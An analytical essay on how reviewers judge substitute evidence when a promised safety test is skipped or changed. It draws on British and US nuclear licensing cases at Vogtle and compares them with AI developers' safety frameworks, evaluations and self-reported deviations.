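# When a promised safety test is not run: how reviewers judge substitute evidence in nuclear licensing and AI

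## Safety cases, promised tests and departures from them

Companies that build hazardous systems have to persuade other people that the systems are safe, partly by promising to test them. A reactor builder tells the regulator which tests it will run before it loads fuel. An AI company might tell the public that it will check whether each new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Sometimes the schedule slips or a result comes out badly, and the company offers other evidence in place of the test it promised. Someone then has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. Nuclear regulators have made such decisions for decades. In AI the practice is only a few years old, and the company that made the promise usually decides.

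### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, links claims to evidence through arguments. A claim is an assertion about safety, for instance that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. An argument explains how the evidence supports the claim and states the assumptions involved. Evidence consists of facts, such as calculations, operating experience and test results.

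Suppose a company is building a small research reactor. The fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so water must keep flowing past it even when the mains power fails. The company claims that the fuel will stay cool through a power cut. Its argument is that a diesel pump will start automatically when the power drops and reach full flow within 30 seconds, while the fuel could go two minutes without flow before overheating. Its evidence is a heat calculation, the maker's records for that type of pump, and a test it has not yet run. Before loading fuel, the company will cut the mains to the installed pump ten times, and the pump must reach full flow within 30 seconds every time.

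A committed test is one that the developer promised in a licence, plan or published policy before anyone knew the result. Its acceptance criterion is the result, fixed in advance, that counts as passing, such as "full flow within 30 seconds, ten times out of ten".

The company writes the safety case. It may hire help with the drafting, but ONR says that the company remains legally responsible and that the people who will use the safety case should help prepare it. Independent reviewers then challenge the text, and the regulator's inspectors may assess it too. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, inspectors sample the case in proportion to the risk rather than recheck everything. They therefore depend a good deal on the company being candid about the weaknesses in its case.

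### Why the promise comes before the result

Safety cases contain promises because the company writes the early ones before there is anything to test. ONR expects a design-stage safety case to be mostly a statement of intent. Before construction, the company should identify the confirmatory work still outstanding, such as the pump test. Before operation, it should show that the plant as built meets the safety criteria.

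If the company promises only to "test the pump" and settles the details later, it can choose its evidence after seeing the results. Suppose the pump is bad and fails one start in five. It will still get through ten starts in a row about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). If the company may run three batches of ten and send the regulator only the best, the chance of reporting ten good starts rises to about 29%. The company would have reported each of those starts truthfully, but the regulator could not tell whether it had run one batch or three.

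A criterion fixed in advance also lets the reviewer know what result would have counted as a failure. Without the 30-second limit, nothing marks a 50-second start as a failure, and engineers who have spent four years on the reactor will find reasons, which they may well believe, why 50 seconds is fine.

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and fourteen service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, was scathing about the aircraft's safety case, and ONR reproduces his criticisms for its inspectors. One concerns the self-fulfilling safety case, whose authors set out to argue that the aircraft is safe and never closely examine what might make it unsafe. ONR also includes a list of traps from Tim Kelly of the University of York, such as the "apologetic safety case", in which the authors concede that something does not quite work as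 intended and then explain why that is all right. Both criticisms describe what people do when they know the answer they need and are free to pick the evidence for it. Neither is specifically about promised tests, but committing to a test takes away some of that freedom.

Setting the pass mark before the test gives a reviewer only some of the assurance needed. If fuel overheats after two minutes without cooling, a company that promised full flow of cooling water within ten minutes could pass its test without showing that the fuel would be cooled in time. The reviewer has to check that the pass mark follows from the safety argument, as well as that it was set before the test.

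### Six ways to depart from a promise

A deviation is any departure from a committed test. Substitute evidence is whatever the company then offers to support the claim that the test was meant to support. The reactor company could depart from its promise in at least these ways:

| Deviation | What the company does | What the reviewer no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Test omitted | Never cuts the mains, and sends a calculation of the starting time | Whether this pump starts at all |
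| Subject changed | Runs the ten starts on a sister pump at the maker's works | Whether the installers wired and piped this pump correctly |
| Method changed | Has an engineer start the pump with a button | Whether the pump notices a power cut by itself |
| Pass mark changed | Accepts 45 seconds | Whether the pump is as quick as the design assumed |
| Test postponed | Cuts the mains a month after loading fuel | Whether the pump works, during the month when it may first be needed |
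| Test failed, result reinterpreted | Blames cold oil for two starts of 50 seconds, and counts the other eight | Whether the pump is reliable, unless the cold-oil story is true |

Some deviations do much more damage than others, and their names are a poor guide to which ones. Moving the pass mark to 45 seconds still leaves 75 seconds before the fuel overheats, and a reviewer might accept the change quickly if the company discloses it. Starting the pump with a button is more serious than it sounds, because it skips the one component that has to work when nobody is in the room.

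The cold-oil explanation is the hardest to judge because the company could be right. If it is, starts with warm oil should all take under 30 seconds and starts with cold oil should not. A reviewer can ask the company to commit to that test before running it. But power cuts happen in winter, so unless the company heats the pump room, cold oil is part of the stated setting and the two slow starts are failures.

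A deviation can also leave everyone better off. The maker may have a more searching test than the one the company wrote into its plan two years earlier. ONR lets companies depart from its principles if they can show equivalent safety outcomes. It may also accept a newly revised safety case in place of the safety review that British nuclear sites normally carry out every ten years, provided that the revision work covered everything the review would have covered and the company documented it properly. Substitutes are therefore acceptable in principle, but the company must show that they cover what the original would have covered.

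When the reviewer learns of a deviation matters about as much as what the deviation is. If the company asks beforehand, the regulator can still refuse, or agree on condition that the company does something extra. In Britain, the regular place to raise such matters is the safety case that comes before operation, where ONR looks for a list, with justification, of whatever the company cannot demonstrate until the next stage. ONR also treats putting off readily fixable shortfalls to a plan with vague dates as a symptom of a poor safety case. Later changes go through change control, the rules on who may alter a commitment, on what grounds and with what record. US reactor law has its own detailed rules on such changes.

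If the company reports the deviation afterwards, the reviewer can judge only the evidence that exists. By then the fuel may be in the reactor, and repeating the test properly may require a shutdown, which puts pressure on everyone to find the substitute adequate. A deviation that the company never reports is worse, because the reviewer continues to give credit for ten power cuts that never took place, and every later decision that relies on the pump is based on the same mistake. Outsiders learn of such cases only when an inspector checks the records or an employee reports them.

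### How AI safety frameworks work

AI developers make such promises in safety frameworks, published policies that set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts eleven other companies that have followed. A developer usually picks a danger, works out how a model could cause it, and sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks, and requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold,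 the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. It publishes the results and describes the safeguards in a system card, a report released with the model.

As with committed tests, the developer says beforehand that it will run these evaluations and what will follow from the result. But the pump supports the safety claim by working, while an AI model supports it by failing, for example by being unable to help with a weapon. If an engineer forgets to open a valve, the pump fails and the engineer looks for the reason, but an evaluator who forgets to give the model its tools may take the resulting failure as evidence that the model is safe.

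Frameworks therefore address elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found commitments on elicitation in seven of them. OpenAI committed to testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and to treating even that result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

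Firm pass marks are rarer. The clearest that METR quotes came from xAI, which would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an in-house set about biology and chemistry. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds for flexibility. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Anthropic says that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's commentators thought, on balance, that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That seems fair, but it leaves a reviewer with much less to hold the company to, because a developer cannot depart from a test it has not named.

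Where AI developers did name their tests, the departures look familiar. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) keeps a list from October 2024 of the places where it had fallen short of its first policy:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy had specified for testing autonomy, without first changing the policy.
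- It ran some evaluations without basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step.
- In one domain it did not design the evaluations to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in the model.

Anthropic reported all four deviations afterwards and judged that they posed minimal risk. It argued that the delay and the new tasks had improved the evaluations, and they may well have. It also lengthened the interval from three months to six in the new policy, under which the same delay would not have been a deviation. The change may have sensibly corrected a bad rule, but Anthropic made that judgment itself after breaking the rule.

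### Who judges

In nuclear power, the reviewer has legal authority over the operator. Nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation in Great Britain without a licence from the regulator, as ONR sets out, and a standard condition of that licence requires an adequate safety case. The operator has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it, but if its substitute evidence does not convince the inspectors, the regulator can attach conditions to its licence and take enforcement action.

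AI developers mostly oversee their own safety decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision afterwards, and have to approve it only when the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic undertakes to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described and to report them, generally in its next risk report. It can also change the policy itself with board approval, and doesn't have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership makes the final decisions, according to the framework text that METR quotes. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes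 "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its own process.

Developers sometimes reach unfavourable conclusions about their own models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded after further evaluations that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability, the first of its models to do so. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced a two-week pause in part of the company's training and said that it now required stronger evidence that models behave as intended. By November, OpenAI was also using terms from the nuclear industry. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These constraints are real and slow the company down, but OpenAI set them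 itself and decides when it has met them.

Outsiders have a growing but limited role. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. It promises a full external review of a risk report only when the report both covers models above its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice send reports on their models to the European AI Office. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

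OpenAI's leaders moved some way towards that position at the end of 2026, when they proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that they left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might have.

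## Find out what was promised and who may change it

When a company skips or alters a test, the reviewer first has to find the exact wording of the company's promise to run it. That wording shows whether the company has departed from its promise, and who may approve the change depends on which document contains it. The reviewer also needs to know what the test was for, because a substitute has to support the same claim.

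A company may need the regulator's permission to use a test that the engineering code allows if its licence specifies a different one. Southern Nuclear runs two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia under combined licences, which cover both building a reactor and operating it. The licences required a "hydrostatic" test, with water under pressure, of the pipework that supplies the control room with breathable air in an emergency. That pipework is hard to dry, and leftover water could form rust that later blew into the control room. The engineering code for such pipes already allowed a test with compressed air in these circumstances, but because the licences said "hydrostatic", Southern Nuclear had to ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in December 2017 for permission to change the word to "pressure". The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* explains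 that the staff agreed because the change followed the code and did not alter the system's design.

### Ranks of commitment in the United States

The NRC approved the AP1000 design once, by a rule, so that each buyer would not have to argue for it again. The rule, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, divides the design document into tiers with different procedures for changing them. Together with the licence and the company's letters to the NRC, they give a reviewer six places to look:

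| Where the promise is | Who approves a change | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | The NRC, by amending the licence | An application before the change |
| ITAAC | The NRC, by amending the licence and, where the text is also in Tier 1, granting an exemption | An application before the change, and a notice once the plant has met the criterion |
| Other Tier 1 information | The NRC, by granting an exemption (and amending the licence if the same text appears there) | An application before the change |
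| Tier 2* information | The NRC, by amending the licence | An application before the change |
| Tier 2 information, and the safety analysis report generally | The company, unless the change meets any of eight criteria | A summary afterwards, at least every six months during construction and every two years in operation |
| Regulatory commitment | The company | Often a notice afterwards, depending on the commitment |

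A combined licence contains inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), all of which the company must meet before it loads fuel. Until then, it may keep building at its own risk. If it cannot meet one, it can correct the plant and try again, ask for an exemption, or petition the NRC to change the rule for everyone. It cannot submit other evidence and load fuel while the NRC reviews it.

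The arrangement also restrains the NRC. Once it has certified the design, it may not demand extra tests or different acceptance criteria for the certified features unless it goes through its own formal change process. A reviewer who thinks of a better test during construction can't simply insist on it, which is a good reason to get the wording right at the start.

Tier 1 contains the ITAAC and the main descriptions of the design, and Tier 2 contains the details. A company that follows Tier 2 satisfies Tier 1, but it may be able to satisfy Tier 1 in another way, so it can depart from Tier 2 and still meet its Tier 1 commitments. The asterisk in Tier 2* marks details that the company may not change without permission, including a natural-circulation cooling test that only the first AP1000 had to run. Many of these restrictions expire when the plant first reaches full power, so a company might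 need permission to change the details of its motor-operated valves only until then.

For ordinary Tier 2 information the company applies a set of criteria that closely follows section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, the general rule for reactors with an operating or combined licence. Under that section, which the online federal code publishes as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the company needs a licence amendment if a change would:

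- make an accident already covered by the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent, or its consequences more than minimally worse;
- do either of those things for a malfunction of equipment important to safety;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

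The company must write down why its change meets none of these criteria, keep the record, and send the NRC a summary.

The list is hard to apply to a dropped test. If the company in the earlier example never tests its diesel pump by cutting the mains, the pump doesn't become more likely to fail, but the company and the regulator know less about it. The company could therefore sincerely conclude that no risk has increased and that it needs no permission. A reviewer has some grounds to object, because section 50.59's definition of a change includes changes to an evaluation that demonstrates that equipment will do its job. But the company decides first whether it needs permission, and unless an inspector looks sooner, the NRC may learn of the decision only from a summary up to two years later.

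Regulatory commitments are specific actions that a company has agreed to take or volunteered in writing to the NRC, such as repeating a pump test after the first year. They don't bind the company as its licence does. US reactor companies manage them under NEI 99-04, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Broadly, a company can change a commitment itself, but it should consult the NRC first if the change is significant for safety, and should notify the NRC of changes to certain commitments that the staff relied on. If a reviewer's approval depends on a commitment, making it a licence condition is safer. AI safety frameworks, which developers can rewrite themselves, are closest to this kind of promise.

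### What the NRC must find before it agrees

Under section 50.12 of the regulations, an exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. At least one of six special circumstances must also apply. In the Vogtle cases, Southern Nuclear relied on the circumstance that applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose or is not necessary to achieve it. Other circumstances include unusual hardship and temporary relief for a company that has tried in good faith to comply.

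Changes to Tier 1 must meet two more conditions. The NRC has to weigh the special circumstances against any loss of safety from making the plants less alike. Standard plants are safer in one respect, because when engineers find a fault in one, the owners of the others know to check for it. The NRC must also refuse the exemption if the change would significantly decrease the safety that the design otherwise provides. This condition does not rule out a small decrease, so a reviewer should ask how large the decrease is even when everyone agrees that the change meets the condition.

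A change to voltage tests on Vogtle's motor-operated safety valves went through this whole process. The ITAAC called for testing alone, but Southern Nuclear wanted to combine the tests with an analysis. According to the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2018), the company applied in August 2017. In October, the NRC published a notice inviting public comments and hearing requests, and nobody commented. The NRC approved the change in April 2018, about seven and a half months after the application.

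A company that wants to depart from an engineering code uses a separate procedure, in section 50.55a(z). It must show either that its alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the code would cause hardship without a compensating increase in quality or safety.

Showing that a substitute is good enough takes different evidence from showing that a test can be skipped. Suppose a code requires an ultrasonic inspection of a pipe weld, but a concrete wall blocks one side of it. A company that proposes a new technique from the accessible side has to show that the technique finds the flaws that matter. A company that proposes not to inspect the weld has to show that removing the wall to inspect it would add little safety, which means estimating what the inspection might have found. Companies have an incentive to blur the two arguments by offering a mediocre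 substitute and stressing how inconvenient the original test would be, but the inconvenience doesn't make the substitute any better. The reviewer should make the company choose one argument and support it fully.

### Where to measure the water at Vogtle

In October 2019 Southern Nuclear asked to move a measurement by up to 22 feet. The case is small enough to follow from start to finish, and the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* explains most of the reasoning.

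An AP1000 reactor sits inside a steel containment vessel, a tall cylinder with a dome on top. In some accidents, steam escapes into the vessel and raises the pressure. Valves then open on a tank above the dome, and water runs down the outside of the steel under gravity. Most of the cooling comes from this water evaporating. The system has to keep the pressure below the vessel's design value for 72 hours without anyone intervening. If the water runs down in a few narrow streams, much of the steel stays dry and gives off less heat, so the company has to test how much of the vessel's circumference gets wet.

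The ITAAC required Southern Nuclear to measure this at the spring line, where the dome meets the cylinder, at an elevation of about 244 feet. The company had found that measuring there made it difficult to install the air baffles, panels that guide cooling air along the vessel, so it asked to measure at any elevation between the spring line and 266 feet. The text was both an ITAAC and part of Tier 1, so Southern Nuclear needed both a licence amendment and an exemption.

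The test was meant to confirm that the water covers as much steel as the safety analysis assumed. The analysis required at least 90% of the surface to be wet from 266 feet down to the drains at the bottom of the upper annulus, the space around the vessel. The new range therefore began at the top of that region, and the company did not propose to accept less coverage. If the water film stayed the same as it flowed down, measuring it slightly higher would not change the result.

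The NRC staff doubted that coverage would stay the same. At a public meeting in January 2020, they pointed out that baffle brackets, lifting lugs, and attachments welded on for scaffolding could divert the film of water below the new measuring point. Southern Nuclear might then measure 90% coverage at 266 feet while the steel at the spring line was drier, and the plant would pass a test that it would have failed at the original position.

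The brackets were a permanent part of the plant, so the company had to show that the water film still gave adequate coverage with them in place. It cited water-distribution tests that Westinghouse ran while seeking approval for the design. Those tests included the brackets, welded joints running in both directions, and steel plates misaligned by the maximum the design allowed, and coverage was still adequate. After the meeting, the staff confirmed from Westinghouse's report that the tests had accounted for these items. The report also indicated that coverage changed little over the steep part of the dome just above the side walls.

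Southern Nuclear said that the lifting lugs and scaffolding attachments were gone and that the dome had a smooth, ground finish. The staff confirmed from the drawings that the approved design did not include these parts, which means they should not have been there. The evaluation cites no inspection of the dome, so the staff seem to have taken the company's word that the parts were gone.

The staff also noted that Southern Nuclear would measure the coverage a second time, at the base of the upper annulus, at both full and lower water flows. They called this additional assurance, but it may be the best evidence in the case, because the water reaching that point has run down the real vessel, past the brackets and anything the builders left behind. If something on the dome had broken up the film, this measurement would have a good chance of showing it.

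However, the second measurement appears in the safety analysis report as Tier 2 information, so it ranks below the ITAAC it helped to relax. The company might later be able to alter it without asking permission, if it concluded that the change met none of the eight criteria. A reviewer who relies on a supporting test should also check that test's rank and consider raising it.

After dealing with the brackets and lugs, the staff made each legal finding in only a paragraph or so. In the finding on special circumstances, they described the underlying purpose of the ITAAC as reasonable assurance that the company had built the plant, and would operate it, in line with its licence and the law. With a purpose that broad, a company could argue that almost any single test was unnecessary. The technical review used a much narrower purpose, that the water must cover the steel as the analysis assumes,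 which led the staff to ask about brackets. The NRC granted both the amendment and the exemption, which looks right on the evidence it had.

### Britain sets goals

British law puts fewer of these promises into ranked text. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires companies to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR sets out what a safety case should achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Its guide and draft principles of 2026 keep that approach. The standard licence conditions require the company to have its own adequate arrangements for commissioning and modifying a plant. The company sorts modifications by their importance to safety, and ONR can specify which ones must wait for its agreement.

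A British company that wanted to measure the water at a point 22 feet higher would probably have begun by deciding for itself how to classify the change. If it had judged the change minor, its own engineers and internal reviewers might have settled the matter and updated the safety case. One of them might have raised the question of the lifting lugs. At Vogtle, the regulator's staff raised it, and they saw the request because the licence specified where to take the measurement.

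The British approach has two advantages. A company doesn't have to spend months getting permission to replace "hydrostatic" with "pressure", and it can't defend a poor test by saying the licence required nothing better. But an outside reviewer has to piece the promise together from the safety case, the commissioning plans and the company's correspondence. In the US system, anyone can compare the old sentence with the new one and read why the NRC allowed the change.

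### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The American rules are moving towards more discretion for the company. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC was given nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finalise them (Mondaq, *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*). In March 2026 it completed Part 53, a separate licensing framework for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). In July it proposed what it called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026).

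The proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, runs to more than 550 pages. Several parts of it would change who decides about a departure:

- Companies could make certain departures from Tier 1 design descriptions without an exemption.
- Under section 50.59, they could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk.
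- They could change some methods of analysis without asking, provided that they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring the uncertainty.
- They could propose alternatives to every requirement in section 50.55a, where the present procedure covers only some. The two standards for approval would stay the same.
- They could justify a departure from the NRC's general design criteria within a licence application, without a separate exemption.

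Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's argument that some of the Tier 1 changes requested at Vogtle "may not have been important to safety", and that more flexibility could prevent delays. The hydrostatic test supports that argument, since the NRC's process added little to what the engineering code already permitted. The water measurement supports it less clearly. The change turned out to be fine, and Westinghouse's tests had already dealt with the brackets, but the NRC staff could ask about them in advance only because Southern Nuclear had to apply for the change.

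That kind of change might still need permission. The proposed freedom applies to Tier 1 design descriptions, but the AP1000 rule lists ITAAC as a separate part of Tier 1. Existing regulations also require NRC approval for any change to a combined licence's terms, which include its ITAAC.

Risk estimates can hide the effect of dropping a test. A risk model of a reactor needs a figure for how often the emergency pump fails to start. If the company skips the start test and runs the model with the old figure, the model will show no increase in risk, because the company has assumed what the test was supposed to check. Power Magazine reports that companies would also have to consider safety margins and backup layers of protection, which may help. A reviewer should still ask where the pump's failure rate came from and whether the missing test would have changed it.

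The NRC's proposed changes did not take effect immediately. The comment period ran until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that he aimed to have the Commission review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The NRC finalised some narrower changes sooner, including an October 2026 rule that lets companies support a commercial licence application with test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments build as demonstrations. Applicants must identify the differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the rule's opponents, and commenters worried that military secrecy and different tolerances for risk could weaken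 independent oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that the underlying safety requirements had not changed.

In November the NRC also changed the procedure for contested hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that hearings on licence amendments will generally follow a track meant for reviews of about 12 months, with firm deadlines for the people running the hearings. The new procedure applies to proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December. Another November rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts. The rule removes the wording under which the Commission could refer licence amendments to the committee, though the Commission can still request a particular review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported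 that the rule would take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC received significant adverse comments by 17 December.

Faster reviews depend on people who know what to ask, and the NRC has been losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. An experienced engineer would think to ask the sort of question raised about brackets and lugs at Vogtle, which might not be on a checklist.

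Anyone reviewing an American deviation from this period should check which rules were in force on the day the company made the change, because the same change could have needed the NRC's permission one year and only a written evaluation in the company's files the next.

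## Check whether the substitute answers the same questions

One test can answer several questions, though its acceptance criterion may cover only one of them. When a company offers a substitute, the reviewer has to list everything the original test would have shown and look for each item in the new evidence. The NRC faced a hard case in September 2019, when Southern Nuclear asked to drop a test of an emergency cooling system at Vogtle and rely instead on several smaller tests and a result from China.

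### A cooler without pumps

After shutdown, the steam generators normally carry away the heat that the fuel still gives off. An AP1000 reactor has a backup for some accidents, the passive residual heat removal heat exchanger. Southern Nuclear's August 2018 *Request for License Amendment* describes it as a bundle of C-shaped tubes standing in a large tank of water inside the containment vessel. When the valves at its outlet open, hot water from the reactor flows up into the tubes and heats the tank. The water in the tubes becomes denser as it cools, so it sinks back towards the reactor and draws more hot water in. This process, called natural circulation, needs no pump.

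The pressure driving the flow is small. Water at 220°F is about a tenth denser than water at 400°F, and the exchanger sits at least 26.3 feet above the hot leg, the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor. By a rough calculation, the cold side outweighs the hot side by the equivalent of 2.6 feet of water, or about one pound per square inch. Hotter water would increase this pressure, but a valve that opened only partway could still use up much of it.

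Each Vogtle unit had to run the exchanger this way before loading fuel. The test would have begun with the reactor's coolant at 540°F (282°C) or more. The operators would have switched off all four coolant pumps, opened the valves and let natural circulation cool the water to 420°F (216°C) or below. Engineers would then have worked out how much heat the exchanger removed:

heat removed per hour = mass of water per hour × heat capacity of water × drop in temperature

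To pass, the exchanger had to remove at least 178 million British thermal units an hour (about 52 megawatts) with the hot leg at 520°F, and at least 111 million (about 33 megawatts) at 420°F. These limits were for a tank at 80°F and a certain number of plugged tubes. Conditions on the day would differ, so engineers would adjust the pass mark afterwards with LOFTRAN, the computer code from the plant's safety analysis. The company had fixed the adjustment method beforehand, so a reviewer would only need to check that the adjustment used only measured conditions, such as the tank's temperature.

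The NRC let Southern Nuclear drop the test in documents dated 19 March 2020 and listed in the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4, Issuance of Amendment* (2020). The public version of the staff's evaluation includes no reason for the request, and the NRC has blacked out a passage where a reader would expect one.

### Take the test apart

The pass mark concerned only heat, but meeting it required every step to work. The test would therefore have answered at least four questions about the plant as built: whether the water starts moving from rest, whether the pipes and valves let enough of it through, whether the exchanger tubes pass enough of its heat to the tank, and whether these steps work together in one sequence.

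A reviewer can find further questions by looking for every document that relies on the test. This test appeared in an ITAAC and in four parts of the safety analysis report, including the part that responds to the Three Mile Island accident. In 2004, the NRC's staff also relied on it for a purpose that a reviewer who looked only at the heat figures would miss. They were reviewing the AP1000 design against general design criterion 37, which requires a design that lets the operator test "the operability of the system as a whole" under conditions as close to the design conditions as practical.

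It also helps to separate new evidence from evidence the company already had to provide. Vogtle's test programme already included a forced-flow test of the exchanger, with the pumps running, and a check of the temperatures in its pipes. An ITAAC already covered the exchanger's height. Southern Nuclear added a measurement of the resistance in the pipework. It also wrote numerical temperature limits into the safety analysis report, which had none, but the test specifications already contained those limits. Most of the "replacement" was therefore work the company would have done alongside the dropped test anyway. That work could still be sufficient, but a long list of supporting tests can make it seem that the company added more to make up for the dropped test than it did.

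### Starting the flow

Southern Nuclear proposed to measure two temperatures to show that water would start to circulate. The supply line to the exchanger had to be above 400°F and the return line below 220°F. Together with the difference in height, those readings would show that the warmest water was at the top and that gravity would push water down through the exchanger once the outlet valves opened.

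They would not show any water moving. Southern Nuclear changed one verb in the test description to reflect this. The old wording called for evidence that natural circulation "initiates", and the new wording says it "can initiate". The staff accepted the change. The new verb is accurate, and anyone who compares the two versions can see what was lost.

Whether circulation will start is the hardest thing to infer from other measurements. Water that has barely begun to move meets much more friction, relative to its speed, than water in a steady flow. The staff reasoned that most of the resistance at first comes from the valves at the exchanger's outlet. They concluded that the system had a "high propensity" to establish natural circulation if the temperature difference was large enough and the configuration was similar enough that small variations would not matter. Separate tests would check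 that the valves worked properly.

"High propensity" seems a fair description of the evidence, but it is a weaker finding than observing flow after opening the valves. A shorter test might have supplied most of the missing evidence. The operators could have stopped the pumps, opened a valve and watched the flow meter for a few minutes, without cooling the plant by 120°F. The public text does not discuss this option. It may have run into whatever difficulty made Southern Nuclear want to drop the full test.

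### Resistance and heat

The new resistance measurement covers the exchanger's whole branch, from the hot leg to the point where the water rejoins the main circuit at a steam generator. Engineers express the resistance as the height of water (the "head") that friction uses up at a given flow:

head lost = resistance × flow²

The design analysis sets the resistance limit at 3.085 × 10⁻⁶ feet per (gallon per minute)². At that limit, friction would use up about 3.1 feet of head at 1,000 gallons a minute, so the 2.6 feet in the rough calculation above could drive about 920 gallons a minute. If the branch as built had twice the permitted resistance, the same head would drive only about 650 gallons a minute.

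Southern Nuclear would take this measurement with the pumps running, and it acknowledged that pumped water might meet different friction than naturally circulating water. Friction depends partly on the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its stickiness. The staff agreed that the measurement would represent natural circulation, because the two flows are similar in size once natural circulation is under way. They noted that the comparison doesn't hold while natural circulation is starting, and for that period they relied on their argument about the valves.

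The new measurement improves on the old test in one respect, because measuring the resistance directly would reveal a partial blockage. The old test could have missed it, since the heat figure could still have been good if the tubes transferred heat better than the analysis assumed.

The forced-flow test became the ITAAC for heat removal. Operators run the pumps at half speed and let the exchanger cool the coolant from at least 350°F to 250°F or below. According to Southern Nuclear's 2018 description of the test, the exchanger must remove at least 84.6 million British thermal units an hour (about 25 megawatts) with water entering at 250°F. The staff called the test a suitable surrogate for showing that the exchanger can remove heat.

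The required temperature ranges of the old and new tests do not overlap. The old test ran from 540°F down to 420°F, and the new one can begin at 350°F. Even if the exchanger does well in the cooler test, someone still has to calculate how it would perform with hotter water and no pumps. That calculation depends on a model of the exchanger, and the only high-temperature natural-circulation test the staff describe in the public text took place in China.

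The staff also saw that the revised ITAAC no longer tested whether natural circulation would start. For that, they relied on the temperature and resistance checks. Those checks are in the safety analysis report, so they rank below an ITAAC, as does the second water measurement on Vogtle's containment vessel.

### The whole system

None of the smaller tests at Vogtle runs the whole sequence. For criterion 37, the staff considered a test at Sanmen 1, the world's first AP1000, in which the owner tripped the pumps and ran the exchanger on natural circulation at high temperature. They concluded that this test could satisfy the criterion for Vogtle "as long as the as-built plant has a similar configuration".

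Twelve ITAAC were to establish that similarity. They covered the exchanger's height, the design and slope of its pipes, its valves and their controls, and its ability to withstand earthquakes. These ITAAC compare Vogtle with the standard AP1000 design, so they show that Vogtle resembles Sanmen only if the builders at Sanmen also followed that design. Westinghouse, which designed both plants, had reviewed the design changes to check this.

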